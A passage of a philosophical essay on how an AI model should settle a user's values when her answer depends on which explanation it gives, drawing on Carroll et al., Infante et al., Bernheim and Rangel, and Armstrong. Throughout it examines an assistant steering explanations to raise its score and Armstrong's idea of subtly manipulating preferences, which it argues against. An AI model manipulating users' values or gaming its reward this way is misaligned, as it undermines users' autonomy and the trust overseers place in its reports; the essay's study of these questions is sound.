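
If the buyer had no view of rude vendors before the test, no explanation can have misrepresented it. Her case is then like Enoch's example of a watch whose reading determines what time it is. It seems the assistant can't have got her value wrong, so it is unclear what it distorted by steering her.

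Some philosophers would say that there was a right answer all along. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's claim that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On that view, whether manners matter does not depend on what the buyer thinks, and an explanation could lead her toward the right answer or away from it. But a developer who relied on this view would have to know the right answer about manners, and would then be using the explanation test to teach values instead of learning them.

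Even if there is no such fact, an explanation can distort other facts. If the buyer comes away thinking that the rude vendor's chocolates taste worse when they don't, she is wrong about her options, which is the kind of error Sobel's procedure is meant to remove. She may also be wrong about herself if she forms a view during the conversation and believes she had always held it. The assistant makes the same mistake if it records her verdict as something it discovered.

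The assistant could avoid both errors, giving the buyer only true facts and telling her that she was making up her mind for the first time, and still choose the explanation that earned it a higher score. Tversky and Thaler's third umpire, who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, helps explain why this would be wrong. If he is right, he could take a bribe without calling any pitch incorrectly, but the losing team would still have a complaint because the bribe decided the calls. The buyer would have a similar complaint if the assistant's score decided what she would value.

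The buyer may also have settled views about how her opinions should form, even if she has none about vendors. Most people would presumably not want an assistant to shape their values for its own benefit, and steering goes against that wish whichever verdict it produces. And if Carlsmith is right that people must create themselves, it matters how much of the creating they do. The buyer does less of it when she chooses between considerations that the assistant arranged for its own benefit than when she looks for them herself.

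This argument shouldn't be taken too far, because parents, friends and novels also shape people's values, and nobody could form any without them. Brandt includes teachers' suggestions among his defects, which shows how few values might survive if all such influence counted against them. But these influences usually come from many people who want different things, and the person can argue with most of them. If millions of people relied on one assistant instead, their values would probably be less varied and they would have fewer examples of other ways to live, even if none of them had a settled view for the assistant to misrepresent.

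## What should the AI conclude when the answer depends on the explanation?

Suppose the assistant knows that a buyer gives conflicting answers about her €4 discount. She calls it a bias after reading explanation A, which attributes it to her irritation, and a preference after reading explanation B, which attributes it to her dislike of rewarding rude people. Both explanations are true, and people on both sides accept them as fair. The assistant still has to buy chocolates for her, so it needs a rule for turning conflicting answers into a decision.

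As before, the polite vendor charges €9 and the rude one €8. She gains €1 by buying the polite vendor's box, whether the discount is a bias or a preference. Buying the rude vendor's box gains her €2 if the discount is a bias but loses her €2 if it is a preference.

If nobody explains anything, she says "preference". After a longer explanation that covers both causes and ends with her irritation, she says "bias". She also has a general wish that her moods not affect what she pays.

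| Rule | Verdict | Box the assistant buys |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer she gives before any explanation | Preference | The polite vendor's |
| Take the answer after the most complete explanation | Bias | The rude vendor's |
| Count only answers that hold under every fair explanation | None | The rule doesn't settle it |
| Average over the three explanations | Two-thirds bias | The polite vendor's |
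| Let her meta-preferences decide | Bias | The rude vendor's |
| Record the value as unsettled and act cautiously | Unsettled | The polite vendor's |

### Her first answer or her best-informed one

If the assistant keeps a person's first answer, it has no reason to slant its explanations, because they can't change the conclusion. But this also makes the explanations pointless. For example, a buyer whose price drifted towards two random digits doesn't know that the digits affected her, so she would stand by the price.

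A similar choice arises when people's preferences change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she requests in future. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it may earn the most reward by soothing her worries about her health. She would then be truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her earlier self.

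In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the AI's actions can change the state. If one course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, designers must choose which reward functions count. They must make this choice in the buyer's case, because buying from the rude vendor is best under one verdict and worst under the other.

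Keeping her first answer means scoring every action by the initial reward function, *R*_θ₀. Carroll and colleagues show that this can entrench whatever a person thinks at the start. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that follows this rule may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The rule also leaves the AI with reasons to influence people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

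Scoring everything by the person's final view gives the AI even more freedom to influence her, since her earlier views don't count. The simplest form of the explanation test does this by recording whatever she says at the end.

Taking her answer after the most complete explanation is a stricter rule, because the assistant can't stop as soon as it hears the answer it prefers. But the order in which the assistant presents the causes could still determine her answer, and the rule favours long explanations, which seem to sway people more than short ones.

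Designers could pick one informed state as the right one and score everything by its reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward and see nothing wrong with it if the designers choose well. But to choose well, the designers must already know which of her possible views should count, which is what they wanted the rule to determine.

### Is there a rational buyer underneath?

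Someone might defend the most complete explanation by arguing that it reveals what the buyer preferred all along. Many behavioural economists make a similar assumption when a person's choices are inconsistent. They treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, a method known as preference purification.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains how the shell distorts the agent's decisions, but nobody explains how the agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

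One of their examples resembles the buyer's two prices. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. The likely reason is that losing something feels worse than failing to gain it. This explains the gap but doesn't show which price is the mistake.

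To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also all available information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better for him. He still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no principle of good reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

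A buyer with SuperReasoner's abilities could know every fact about her discount and still answer differently after A than after B. This argument doesn't apply to every bias. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because prices can be ranked objectively. The buyer who follows random digits is closer to the electricity case than the one who marks down a rude vendor.

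Defenders of purification don't need to assume an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purified preferences can rest instead on structural rationality, which is roughly the requirement that a person's preferences fit together, however she arrived at them. On this view, the buyer ought to have a consistent preference, though she doesn't already have one hidden inside her.

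However, a duty to be consistent doesn't determine which consistent preference she should adopt. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that rational people should have precise preferences but denies that this lets anyone measure their welfare precisely before they have formed those preferences. In Thoma's example, someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large flat close to nature may have no settled view of how much space is worth how much commuting. She may be rationally required to pick an exchange rate and keep to it, but several rates would be equally permissible, and until she picks one there may be no fact about which flat is better for her.

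Thoma sees two dangers in ignoring this. Economists may correct choices that weren't against anyone's interests, and they may use their own values to decide what people prefer, for example by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack. An assistant designed by thrifty engineers could likewise assume that its customers really prefer the cheaper box.

Economists who study whole populations can't practically ask each person to settle the matter, as Thoma notes, but a personal assistant easily could. Even so, if the buyer picks one verdict just to get on with her shopping, her underlying wishes may remain as vague as before.

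### Counting only the answers that hold

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to judge what is better for people who choose inconsistently. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. As *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains, this approach relies directly on choices, without unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them, so it doesn't require an inner agent.

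The method separates the things people choose between from what Bernheim and Rangel call "ancillary conditions". According to Infante and colleagues, these are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person, such as where food stands on a counter. If the explanation counts as such a condition, the buyer's choices look like this:

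| Options | Her choice after A | Her choice after B |
|---|---|---|
| Polite vendor's box or nothing | Polite vendor's box | Polite vendor's box |
| Rude vendor's box or nothing | Rude vendor's box | Nothing |
| Rude vendor's box or polite vendor's box | Rude vendor's box | Polite vendor's box |

The two explanations give the same answer only in the first row, so the assistant can conclude that the polite vendor's box is better for her than nothing, but it can't rank the two boxes. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion doesn't settle every comparison. That limit is an advantage when an AI might otherwise settle the question by choosing an explanation.

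Unlike the position of a cake, though, an explanation can teach her something. If A mentions a fact that B leaves out, her answer after A is better informed and probably deserves more weight. The rule therefore works best when the explanations contain the same facts and differ only in order, emphasis or wording.

The results also depend on which explanations count as fair. If half of all buyers change their answer between A and B, as in the earlier example, the rule gives a verdict only for the other half. Adding more explanations can reduce the share of buyers who get a verdict but never raise it, and a sufficiently misleading explanation would leave hardly any verdicts. An assistant that judged fairness could therefore steer people by choosing which explanations to list, as it could by removing explanations from the developer's menu.

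Bernheim and Rangel suggest a way to narrow the list. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the analyst can discard choices people make when something impairs their ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intend. The assistant could ignore an answer she gives while the vendor is still shouting. But she can hear both A and B on a quiet evening and understand them both, so this rule doesn't help with her conflicting answers.

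### Averaging over explanations

The assistant can decide by averaging over the explanations whenever one option has the highest average gain. Two of the buyer's three explanations lead to "bias". If all three count equally, the rude vendor's box gains her an average of 2/3 × €2 − 1/3 × €2 = €0.67. The polite vendor's box gains her €1, so the assistant buys that one.

The rude vendor's box is the better choice only if "bias" gets more than 75% of the weight. Someone could achieve this by adding two more explanations about her mood. Four of the five explanations would then lead to "bias", and the average gain would be 4/5 × €2 − 1/5 × €2 = €1.20. The assistant would switch to the rude vendor even though her values hadn't changed.

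Armstrong has proposed a similar treatment for contradictory preferences, in which an AI would give each one a weight and add them up. He expects this to produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Weighting preferences makes sense when someone really has both and each has its own strength. But the buyer's two answers may only show what she says when she is thinking mainly about one consideration. If so, the weights come from the list of explanations rather than from her.

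Averaging also gives an exact value when her own may be less exact. With the original three explanations, the average for the rude vendor's box is €8.67, a figure she has never given and might not recognise as hers.

### Letting her decide how she may change

The buyer wants her moods not to affect her prices, and this meta-preference supports calling the effect a bias. But she may also want to be someone who stands up to rude people, which supports calling it a preference. The explanation she hears may determine which of these wishes she thinks of, so the same conflict can recur among her meta-preferences.

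The assistant shouldn't always follow a meta-preference, even a clear one. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also point out that the usual picture of an ideal judge as calm, informed and unhurried itself depends on a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. The buyer might believe that her anger at the stall showed her what she cares about and that a quiet evening made her forget it. If the assistant then relied on her calmest and best-informed answer, it would overrule her own view of which answers to trust.

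Franklin and colleagues add another kind of preference, about how one's preferences are formed. Someone might be happy to end up disregarding vendors' manners but object to getting there through an assistant's selective explanations. The method would then matter as well as the result. They also distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation, and mention several accounts of where the line might fall, each of which leads to a different judgment of the assistant.

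On one account, unconscious influence is objectionable because the person can't correctly understand why she has her new preference. The buyer knows what the assistant told her but may not know why it chose that explanation. If it was trying to raise its score, she misunderstands part of the reason for her own view, so the change looks impermissible.

According to another account, influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Like Anthropic's definition of manipulation, this account probably wouldn't count either A or B as manipulative, whatever the assistant's motive.

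On a third account, what matters is whether the influence serves her interests or those of whoever is exerting it. By this test, an assistant that steers her for its own benefit does wrong. But the test can't be used to find the right verdict, because whether buying from the rude vendor is in her interest depends on whether her discount is a bias.

The last account allows guidance that helps people achieve their existing goals without changing those goals. It clearly allows telling the buyer about the random digits if she already wants to pay what things are worth to her. Explaining the rude-vendor discount is harder to classify, because if she had no view about vendors' manners, the explanation may give her a new goal without replacing an old one.

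These accounts could therefore rule out some ways of changing her mind without settling what the assistant should conclude. The assistant might satisfy all of them by choosing between A and B at random, and she would still leave with one of two opposite verdicts. Franklin and colleagues mainly call for researchers and society to work out what makes a change permissible. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which has no explicit way to express a person's preferences about moving from one view to another.

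### Treating the value as unsettled

The assistant could instead record that her answer depends on the explanation and look for an action that is acceptable either way. Buying from the polite vendor gains her €1 under both verdicts, so the assistant can help her without deciding what she values. Compared with buying from the rude vendor, this leaves her €1 worse off if "bias" is the right verdict and €3 better off if "preference" is.

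Carroll and colleagues define a strict version of this rule. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, as judged from state θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. The rule allows influence only if every version of the person finds the result acceptable.

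The rule works for the buyer partly because the assistant considers only two standards. It fails if she might also reject her discount by settling on €6 for both boxes.

| What the boxes are worth to her | Gain from the polite vendor's box | Gain from the rude vendor's box | Gain from buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 each | €1 | €2 | €0 |
| €10 from the polite vendor, €6 from the rude one | €1 | −€2 | €0 |
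| €6 each | −€3 | −€2 | €0 |

With the third row included, the assistant can't safely buy either box. The more seriously it takes the possible explanations, the less it can do for her. Going without chocolate for a week does her little harm, but an assistant managing her savings or medical care could do a lot of harm by waiting.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which preferences an AI should serve and found this kind of trade-off throughout. By their account, six can lead to undesirable influence, and the other two, including the cautious rule, can leave the AI doing little or nothing.

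In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he became a believer he would always want them. The first exposure scores minus 100 points by his original view, and each later one scores plus 100 by his new view. An AI that scores each moment by what Bob thinks at the time will therefore gain by converting him if it has at least three turns. Under the cautious rule, it can only do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, so the AI can't tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's views to follow.

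Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the AI has nothing left to learn. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes.

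A real assistant would also have to find out whether a value is unsettled, using the results of an experiment in which a developer randomly assigns explanations to many people. In the example where half the buyers change their answer, most of those who say "bias" after hearing explanation A would have said "preference" after hearing B. So an assistant that knows only that a buyer said "bias" after A should consider that buyer's value more likely unsettled than settled.

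The assistant could sensibly accept a verdict when the evidence suggests that other fair explanations would lead to the same one, as with the random digits. Otherwise, it could take an action that is good under every plausible verdict, if there is one. If there isn't, it could tell the buyer that people's answers to this question often depend on how someone puts it, and let her decide, ideally before the purchase is urgent. That warning could influence her too, but she would at least know that she was making a choice and not reporting a fact about herself.

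### Should an AI ever push someone towards an answer?

If the buyer decides, she may reject whatever the assistant has worked out about her. Armstrong considered this problem as part of a plan for an AI to combine a person's partial and contradictory preferences into one consistent set of values. He expected that people told "this is what you really prefer" would almost inevitably answer "no", because they dislike having values imposed on them.

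He suggested involving people in building the set, so that they would be more willing to accept it. He added that if the AI's designers were confident that the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent. Someone might insist that her true preferences differ subtly from any the AI names, and the manipulation would offset this rebellious impulse.

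The reader replied that the AI could let people have those moments and change the set of values if they thought they wanted to. They might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well. But if they found out the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

The reader's objection seems stronger than Armstrong's argument. If the assistant manipulated the buyer into accepting its verdict on the discount, her agreement would no longer be evidence that the verdict suited her, and the assistant would lose one of the few ways to discover a mistake. Its designers would need other grounds for confidence. They might have good evidence that a set of values avoids disaster, but that would hardly help them judge whether she should care about a vendor's manners.

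Armstrong's own view of values also weakens the case for manipulation. He holds that the AI constructs the consistent set of values rather than discovering it, and that it can do so in many acceptable ways. If the buyer rejects one version, the AI can look for another that is equally safe and that she will accept without manipulation.
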